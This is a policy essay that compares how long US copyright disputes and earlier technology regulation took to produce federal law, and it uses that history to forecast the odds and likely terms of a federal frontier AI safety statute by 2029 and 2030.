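Congress can pass a major copyright law in much less time than the law takes to settle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act became law in October 1998, three years after the White Paper on the internet appeared in September 1995. Rosenblatt and Singer instead trace the act's safe harbours to the *Netcom* case, but that ruling also came in 1995.

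*The Internet Threat* describes the White Paper's argument as being that copyright owners needed new rights to offset any potential loss from the new technology, but should keep any potential gain. A bill passed only because copyright owners and telephone companies each had something the other needed. If AI developers and copyright owners reached that position in 2027, a comparable law could be in force by 2030.

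But the dispute over the internet continued after the 1998 act, and fifteen years later courts were still working out what the act meant for YouTube. An AI statute passed quickly could likewise be followed by a decade or more of lawsuits over its terms.

### The comparison with smartphone patents

Davies and Naydonov (2024), partners at the law firm White & Case, argue in *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* that most earlier copyright fights over technology were simple, with one side suing one company. Even so, Oracle's suit against Google over copied programming code lasted from 2010 to 2021, with two trials and two appeals. By November 2024, more than 30 AI copyright suits were under way, and those over generative AI were spread across seven federal trial courts.

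They think the closest match is the patent suits involving Apple, Samsung, Microsoft, Motorola and others that followed the iPhone. The phone went on sale in June 2007, and most of the litigation was over by 2018, about 11 years later. Eleven years after ChatGPT's release would be 2033.

That date falls between the shortest of Rosenblatt and Singer's durations and their median, but it measures something different. Litigation can end because the parties tire of paying for it, even if the law remains unclear. Many of the phone makers were also rivals with their own patents, so a company that sued could expect to be sued in return. A novelist who sues an AI developer faces no such threat, but has less to offer in a deal. The forecast also rests on a single case. As support, the article cites ChatGPT's eventual answer that the smartphone comparison was the best one. This is weak evidence, because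 ChatGPT's first answer called the comparison only a "partial analogy" and changed after the author pressed the point.

Davies represented Oracle against Google and also represented Stephen Thaler, who sought copyright in a picture made by a machine. Those cases may make long lawsuits seem normal, but the prediction of slow progress has been right so far. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and did not get its appeals ruling until September 2026.

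Davies and Naydonov estimate that a typical appeal takes about a year, and often longer in important cases. If the judge in the OpenAI case ruled in mid-2027, an appeals court might decide in 2028 or 2029 and the Supreme Court in 2029 or 2030. The Supreme Court can also take a case before the appeals courts disagree, as it did in Google v. Oracle. The dispute could therefore be settled by the end of 2030, but only if there are few delays, the ruling is clear and Congress leaves the result alone.

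### Whether it helps to ask for payment

Ginsburg argues that copyright owners do better when they ask for payment for a new use than when they try to stop it. In Wu's account of radio, judges saw no risk that ASCAP wanted to destroy the new medium, which may have made them more willing to rule for songwriters. Ginsburg's argument also fits player pianos, where Aeolian and its publishers wanted exclusive control over rolls and Congress gave copyright owners a fee instead. In *Texaco*, publishers who were already selling convenient licences won.

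Asking for payment has not always worked better than asking for a ban. The publisher Williams & Wilkins offered to license photocopying for a reasonable royalty and lost its lawsuit. The film studios failed to stop the Betamax in court, and also failed to get a levy from Congress. Record companies have sought only payment from US broadcast radio for decades, without winning a right to it. When they sought to shut down Napster and Grokster, they succeeded.

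Asking for payment probably helps copyright owners most in court, where it reassures judges that a ruling for the owners will not take a useful technology away from the public. It helps less in Congress if those who would have to pay have influence there. In the AI cases, publishers can cite their licensing deals as evidence that they do not want to ban chatbots. Developers can respond with the Department of Justice's point about the cost of licences.

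### Why disputes last, and when Congress imposes a licence

Wu explains the disputes as contests over a cost advantage. Suppose a sheet-music publisher spends 50 cents to supply a song and a roll maker spends 30 cents, partly because the roll maker has better technology and partly because it pays the composer nothing. A law that added 25 cents to the cost of a roll would protect the publisher from competition. A 10-cent fee paid to the publisher would leave the roll maker in business but transfer half of its 20-cent advantage. The publisher will lobby for one or the other, and the roll maker will spend money to prevent both.

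They could save that money by agreeing on a fee at the start if they knew what the government would do, but Wu thinks they usually cannot know. Major new ways of distributing works appear about once a decade at most, so there are few past deals to copy. Courts, Congress, regulators and antitrust officials may all intervene, and no one can be sure how well a new rule will work. On Wu's account, clear and predictable government action would end a dispute quickly, whichever side it favoured.

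The Betamax case supports this, since the fight over video recorders largely ended after the Supreme Court ruled and Congress declined to act. In the cable dispute, where the FCC also had a say, bargaining continued for eight years after the first Supreme Court ruling.

Wu finds a pattern from 1900 to 1976 in which courts denied incumbents new rights and Congress then created a compulsory licence. Player pianos and cable fit this pattern exactly. By Wu's count, the copyright statute now has seven licensing schemes of this general kind, along with immunities for internet companies and makers of digital recorders. Cable systems alone had paid about $2.3 billion under their licence by 1997.

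There was a practical reason to deny incumbents a veto. Wu cites a study that found broadcasters agreed between 1968 and 1972 to only one waiver of the FCC's limits on distant stations. The rules may not have had time to work, but more likely broadcasters did not want to help a competitor.

The first half of the pattern has recurred more often than the second. Courts also refused to let copyright owners stop video recorders, library photocopying, book scanning and YouTube, though they ruled against Napster and Grokster. But Congress did not create a licence after the Betamax or Google Books rulings. The difference seems to be that the earlier winners still needed something after their court victories. Roll makers feared that Congress would give composers full control, and cable companies wanted secure access to the cities. Sony and Google already had what they needed, so they could stay out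 of any deal.

If the courts hold that AI training is fair use, developers, like Sony after the Betamax ruling, would have little reason to accept a compulsory licence unless Congress offered them something else they wanted, such as a federal override of state AI laws. If developers lose, a licence would be the obvious compromise.

### Who has to agree

Litman focuses more on who writes the terms, arguing that the industries that negotiate a copyright bill protect themselves and burden everyone else. The 1909 act gave each type of work its own list of rights. The owner of a play controlled public performances of it, the owner of a song controlled only performances for profit, and the owner of a book had no performance right. The 1976 act replaced these lists with broad rights and narrow exceptions. Litman argues that the specific provisions of both acts soon became outdated, and that the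 law hindered industries that had not taken part in the negotiations.

This theory explains the content of the statutes very well, including how little the 1998 act did for internet users. Litman names an exception, a 1980 amendment on computer programs that came from an expert commission. The theory is less useful for explaining disputes that courts decided, and it would not have predicted that people outside the negotiations would defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act.

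This history suggests that record companies, big publishers and the largest AI developers would write any AI licence to suit themselves, and that small developers and people who wrote old blog posts would have to accept the terms.

Olson's "iron law of consensus", from a 1989 article of that name that Litman cites, is that Congress does not change copyright law until the affected industries have settled their differences. Litman gives the example of a 1987 satellite television bill that satellite companies supported but the major networks did not. In the spring of 1988, a House subcommittee repeatedly scheduled sessions to work on the bill and cancelled each one because the industries had not agreed. They reached a compromise in July, and Congress passed it that autumn.

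A 2006 bill would have created a blanket licence for streaming songs, much like the one Congress passed in 2018. Rosenblatt and Singer report that it failed because the industry factions could not agree on the details and felt little urgency, since streaming was still a small business. By 2018, streaming had become the industry's main source of income and the services were facing large lawsuits, so both sides needed the licence.

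Congress can pass a copyright law without the agreement of every affected group. It passed the 1909 act over the objections of some music publishers, and the 1998 act while many libraries and scholars were still unhappy with it. Congress seems to need agreement only from the groups with enough influence to stop a bill. This theory is hard to test, because often the only proof that a group could stop a bill is that it stopped one.

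Both AI developers and copyright industries support the federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas, so it is much more likely to pass than the bills that would make developers liable for training. A training bill probably won't pass until a court ruling gives one side a reason to bargain.

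## Whether the copyright record carries over to frontier AI rules

A ruling on AI training would give either publishers or developers a reason to ask Congress for a deal. Frontier AI rules have no equivalent of the OpenAI case, so Congress will need some other reason to act. The copyright disputes can still help forecast those rules if Congress handles AI safety much as it handled copyright, which it does in some respects.

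### The case that Congress will behave the same way

In 1989 Litman counted nineteen copyright bills before Congress. She called that a typical number and noted that few such bills became law. AI safety bills were in a similar position in September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none had a critical mass of support. Besides the FRONTIER Act, members had introduced a bill for an AI testing programme at the Energy Department and another that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a fourth with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

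Lawmakers were also waiting for other people to agree. Ted Cruz said his committee needed a bipartisan deal to move a bill. Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could write some of the results into law. Reed Smoot had made much the same suggestion to songwriters and piano makers in 1908.

Some terms of the AI rules also resemble those of earlier copyright laws. Federal preemption would free AI developers from some state duties if they followed federal ones, and the safe harbours of 1998 were conditional too. The 1909 act made manufacturers report how many rolls and records they produced, while the new state laws make developers report safety incidents. Lawmakers have also exempted businesses that might have fought a law. The 1909 act exempted most jukeboxes from performance fees, and the California and New York laws exempt small developers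 from their main duties.

Fees are the part of the copyright record that carries over least well to frontier AI rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would pay a verifier, but nobody would pay the people a dangerous model puts at risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Songwriters who lose royalties know it and can join an organisation that bargains for them, but nobody knows in advance who would die in an attack enabled by an AI model. Safety groups try to represent those people, but they cannot accept a payment on their behalf, as songwriters accepted two cents per piano roll. Without a bargain, a law would most likely come after a disaster that made voters demand one.

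Lawsuits also put less pressure on developers. Copyright owners can sue over copying that has already happened, and the threat of large damages pushed the streaming services to negotiate in 2018. If a catastrophe has not happened, there is usually no injured person who can sue. State laws may supply some of the missing pressure, because a developer that dislikes three different sets of state rules has a reason to accept a federal one. Record companies wanted a federal law against bootleg albums in 1971 for a similar reason.

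The executive branch can act alone. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June had shown that he was at least partly right. The FCC's freeze on cable television is a copyright precedent, but the FCC announced its rules and argued about them for years, whereas the government withdrew Anthropic's models without any published standard. This power reduces a president's need for a statute and gives developers more reason to want one that limits him.

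AI developers are also entrants when they compete with publishers, but the largest are incumbents when a new company tries to build a rival model. If a safety audit costs $5 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A large developer might therefore support a rule that costs it money, because the rule would burden smaller rivals more. The revenue thresholds in current laws limit this advantage, though an exempt company would face the full cost as soon as it grew past them.

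Litman adds a reason why Congress might rely less on industry this time. People in the copyright business often said copyright was too complicated for most members of Congress, but she points out that Congress manages to write tax law. It gave copyright fewer staff and resources than tax because copyright was less politically sensitive. AI safety could get as much attention as tax, and members could then write the rules themselves. Republican senators showed little sign of this in September, when they barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch despite the industry's recent warnings about national security.

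Some of the differences could slow regulation. The lack of lawsuits and executive power each remove a source of pressure on Congress. The public nature of the harm makes the timing less predictable, since a law may not pass until an unpredictable event prompts it.

### Fast in the states and Europe, slow in Congress

The EU adopted its AI Act about 19 months after ChatGPT's release, and California enacted SB 53 after 34 months. In the copyright disputes where Congress had not legislated in advance, its quickest first statute, on piano rolls and records, took about eight years. On this comparison, the copyright record would have been a poor guide to frontier AI rules.

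But the comparison is partly unfair, because states have little power to write their own copyright laws, whereas they can regulate AI unless Congress stops them. A single state can also act without the agreement of the country's broadcasters, governors and trade associations. The EU looks faster than it was, too, because its negotiators could add duties for general-purpose models to a bill that predated ChatGPT.

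Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute after four years, which fits the copyright record. In nine of the eleven copyright cases, Congress had not legislated in advance, and it passed no statute within six years in any of those nine. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 9% chance of a federal frontier AI law by January 2029. One of the nine cases had a statute by year eight, so the same rule gives an 18% chance by November 2030.

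A first law may also leave important questions open. New York amended its AI safety law within three months of signing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the law still had no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. Frontier AI laws use similar terms, and their thresholds may become outdated much faster.

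### Margarine and the butter lobby

American factories began making margarine in the mid-1870s. It was cheaper than butter and, with yellow colouring, looked much like it. Some shops sold it as butter. Dairy farmers complained, and New York passed a labelling law in 1877. Other states followed, and several later banned margarine altogether.

In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year for a licence. In 1902 it raised the tax on coloured margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on the uncoloured kind to a quarter of a cent. Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a packet of dye for customers to mix in at home.

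The federal taxes lasted until 1950. By then manufacturers were using American cottonseed and soybean oil, so many farmers had a reason to oppose the taxes. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban on coloured margarine until 1967.

The butter industry had a respectable argument for taxing its competitor because fraud was a real problem, but the tax went much further than preventing fraud. Large developers could abuse frontier AI rules in the same way, by using safety requirements against smaller rivals or against models that anyone can download. But the current campaign for strict rules has no close equivalent of the dairy farmers. Many of its most committed supporters are safety groups, which do not sell a competing product, and the industries that AI threatens most have concentrated on copyright and digital replicas.

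### Ride-hailing and the override of city rules

Uber started carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010. Within months, city and state regulators ordered it to stop, but it kept operating. In 2012 Lyft began letting people drive passengers in their own cars, and Uber soon did the same. Taxi owners objected that these drivers were doing the same work without the permits taxis needed.

California's utilities regulator legalised ride-hailing services in September 2013, on condition that companies got permits, ran background checks and carried insurance. Colorado passed the first state statute in 2014, and by the middle of 2017 nearly every state had one. Many of these laws stopped cities from adding their own requirements. Uber and Lyft left Austin in May 2016 after voters kept a rule requiring drivers to give fingerprints. Texas overrode the rule a year later, and the companies came back.

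The taxi industry lost badly. A permit to run one taxi in New York sold for more than $1 million at its peak, then lost most of that value. Congress never passed a general ride-hailing law. The status of drivers remained in dispute long after the services were legal, and California's highest court did not uphold a ballot measure treating them as contractors until 2024.

AI developers want Congress to override state AI rules, as the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules for Uber. So far they have found this harder, probably in part because states have more political power than Austin did. Austin could do little to stop the legislature, but governors and state lawmakers have allies in both parties in Congress. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium showed how quickly support for an override can collapse when those allies object. Uber also had millions of passengers who wanted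 it to stay, whereas an audit requirement would hardly affect most people who use a chatbot.

### Steamboats and medicines

Steamboats began regular commercial service in the United States in 1807, and their boilers soon began to explode. After an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, Congress considered a safety bill but did not pass it. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July, 31 years after commercial service began.

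The law required regular inspections, but it contained no proper standard for a safe boiler, and the owner paid the inspector's fee. Under the law, an explosion also counted as evidence of the owner's negligence in a lawsuit. Explosions continued, and after another series of disasters Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. It created a federal inspection service and required pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers and pilots.

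Federal drug law also became stricter in stages. Members of Congress had been proposing national food and drug laws since 1879, but Congress did not pass a general one until 1906. The 1906 law banned false labels and adulterated products but did not require companies to test a drug before selling it. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

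A stronger drug bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 became law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Companies now had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been working on a drug bill, mainly to lower prices. Congress dropped his plan for compulsory licences on drug patents and kept the parts that fitted the scandal.

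These cases exaggerate how reliably disasters lead to legislation, partly because people remember the disasters that led to a law. Between 1816 and 1848, more than 200 American steamboat explosions killed about 2,500 people, but Congress passed only one major safety law. Disasters seem to have led to laws fastest when a bill was already pending, as in 1938.

### The dates and terms that each comparison suggests

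Each interval in the table starts when the product reached the market, except the one for drug law, which starts with the disaster. The fourth column applies each interval to AI, counting from November 2022.

| Past cases | First state rules | First federal law | Equivalent for AI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, the nine cases without an earlier statute | Rarely possible | 8 to 71 years, or never | Federal law in 2030 to 2093, or never | Fees, licences and exemptions |
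| Margarine | About 2 years | About 11 years | State rules in 2024, federal law in 2033 | Labels, taxes and bans |
| Ride-hailing | 3 years; nearly all states in 7 | Never | State rules from 2025, in most states by 2029 | Permits, insurance and limits on city rules |
| Steamboats | Not counted | 31 years, then 45 for an effective law | Federal law in 2053, then 2067 | Inspections, then licences and tests |
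| Drug law, 1938 and 1962 | Not counted | 8 and 11 months after a disaster | Federal law within a year of a disaster | Proof of safety, then approval before sale |

The histories of margarine and ride-hailing come closest to predicting the date of the first state AI safety law, September 2025. Neither gives much reason to expect a quick federal law. Both also differ from AI safety because they involved an established industry defending its sales against a cheaper rival.

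Drug law is a better guide than copyright to what AI rules will require. The AI laws in California and New York resemble the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act because they deal mostly with what companies must disclose. Drug companies did not have to show that a product was safe until after the 1937 deaths, or wait for approval until after thalidomide. If AI follows the same course, Congress could pass a disclosure law without a crisis but would probably require approval before release only after people had been hurt.

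OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework falls between the first two stages of drug law. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the center could not block the model, and that a developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, but it let the FDA refuse an application. Without that power, the center would depend heavily on public pressure and on having enough staff to finish its evaluations in time.

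### AI progress may be faster than legislation

AI models may change a great deal during a single two-year Congress. The older technologies also improved while lawmakers argued about them, but a steamboat in 1838 posed much the same kind of danger as one in 1824.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

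Their forecast had moved sharply. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster among them had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the change. METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

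Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods, whose central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

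In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Experiments need computing power, and a shortage of it could hold back research even if AI supplied unlimited labour.

METR's broader measurements rely less on one company's private evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

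At that rate, the time horizon would be about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in January 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin. By January 2029 it would be about 4,000 hours, or two working years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace an error of that size would move the dates by only about four months, and a change in the trend would matter much more.

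The 1998 copyright act took three years from the White Paper to the president's signature. A frontier AI bill that started in January 2027 and took as long would become law in January 2030. If Lifland and colleagues are right, superhuman AI researchers will arrive more than two years before that. Developers will then be subject to the EU's rules, the state disclosure laws and any action the president takes. Even if the forecast is two years too early, the law might come too late to affect how developers built the first such systems.

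### What forecasters expect from Congress

Forecasters have been right to doubt that Congress would act quickly. The final forecast on a RAND Forecasting Initiative question was a 1% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before 2026, and none did.

The odds for 2026 were higher but still low:

- In March traders on the betting market Kalshi put the chance of an AI regulation law by the end of the year at 32%, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*.
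- The same month, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24%.
- At the end of May, traders on another market, Polymarket, gave a federal AI safety bill a 13% chance of becoming law before 2027, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*.
- In July Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21%, with 820 forecasters.

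These figures do not all describe the same event. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the Polymarket rules, under which a law could count if it banned certain models or restricted how developers trained or used them. A law like California's, which mainly requires disclosure, might not qualify. The Metaculus question also allowed an executive order. With a few weeks left in the year, all these chances are now close to zero.

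Longer-range questions are more useful. The forecasts below come from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The page for its question on mandatory catastrophic-risk evaluations listed most of them in June 2026. The forecast on a government veto comes from another Metaculus question, *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025).

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters |
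|---|---|---|
| The US government has a formal veto over the release of frontier models before 2028 | 10% (August 2025) | 72 |
| Federal law, regulation or executive order requires safety checks before January 20, 2029 | 35% | 167 |
| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluation | 75% | 63 |
| Cybersecurity laws for powerful AI by 2030 | 85% | 59 |
| Accredited bodies must evaluate certain AI systems for catastrophic risk before 2035 | 45% | 34 |

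The forecast on safety checks was also 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). Either the new state laws and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models did not raise it by the following June, or something else offset their effect. The forecast on a veto was made before the withdrawal and is probably too low now.

None of these forecasts accounts for the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Some Democrats also oppose preempting state AI laws, which is what developers most want from a federal law.

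### Conditional forecasts to January 2029

The forecasts below concern a federal statute that would require frontier developers to take safety measures, such as publishing frameworks, reporting incidents, or undergoing audits or tests. The deadline is January 20, 2029, when the next presidential term begins. A "disaster" is an event in which AI plays a clear part and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the thresholds in California's law. A "deal" means that leaders of both parties, the White House and most of the largest developers support the same bill.

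| What happens before the deadline | Chance of this | Chance of a statute if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| A deal without a disaster | 24% | 60% | 14% |
| Neither | 56% | 5% | 3% |

The total is about 29%, much higher than the 9% from the copyright cases, because Congress already has detailed bills and developers have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws. It is somewhat lower than the 35% Metaculus forecast for safety checks, a question that a regulation or executive order could also satisfy.

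The chance of a disaster is the least certain number in the table, since no past record gives a good base rate for it. Setting it at 10% would lower the total to about 25%, and setting it at 40% would raise the total to about 37%. The chance of a statute after a disaster is only 60% because many steamboat explosions led to no statute and a disaster late in 2028 would leave Congress little time.

The likely content depends on the same events:

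- If Congress acts without a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that the law requires published safety frameworks and an 85% chance that it overrides some state safety rules. There is about a 50% chance that it lets the government block a dangerous model, since three of the four federal proposals from 2026 included some version of that power. Routine approval before every major release is much less likely, at about 10%.
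- If Congress acts after a disaster, the chance of a power to block models rises to about 85%, and the chance of routine approval to 40%.
- Whatever Congress does, there is about a 75% chance that the executive branch again delays, restricts or withdraws an American frontier model before the deadline. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another.

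By November 2030, when a new president will have been in office for nearly two years, the chance of a federal statute rises to about 45%. The chance that the rules will have settled by then is about 5%, because regulators would still be defining the terms of any new law while the models it covered kept changing.

Several events would substantially change these numbers. If the largest developers and the leaders of the main congressional committees endorsed one bill during 2027, the chance of a statute by January 2029 should rise to about 50%, and to 60% if Trump also supported it. A firm veto threat would reduce it to about 15%, and most of that chance would depend on a disaster changing the president's mind. A court ruling that struck down California's or New York's law would give developers less reason to bargain and should lower the forecast to about 20%.

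If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 without a disaster, the chance of a statute should rise only to about 35%, because Congress would still need time and a president willing to sign. The chance of further executive action should rise to about 90%. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and the growth in time horizons has clearly slowed, Congress will have more time before the most dangerous systems arrive, but probably less reason to hurry.
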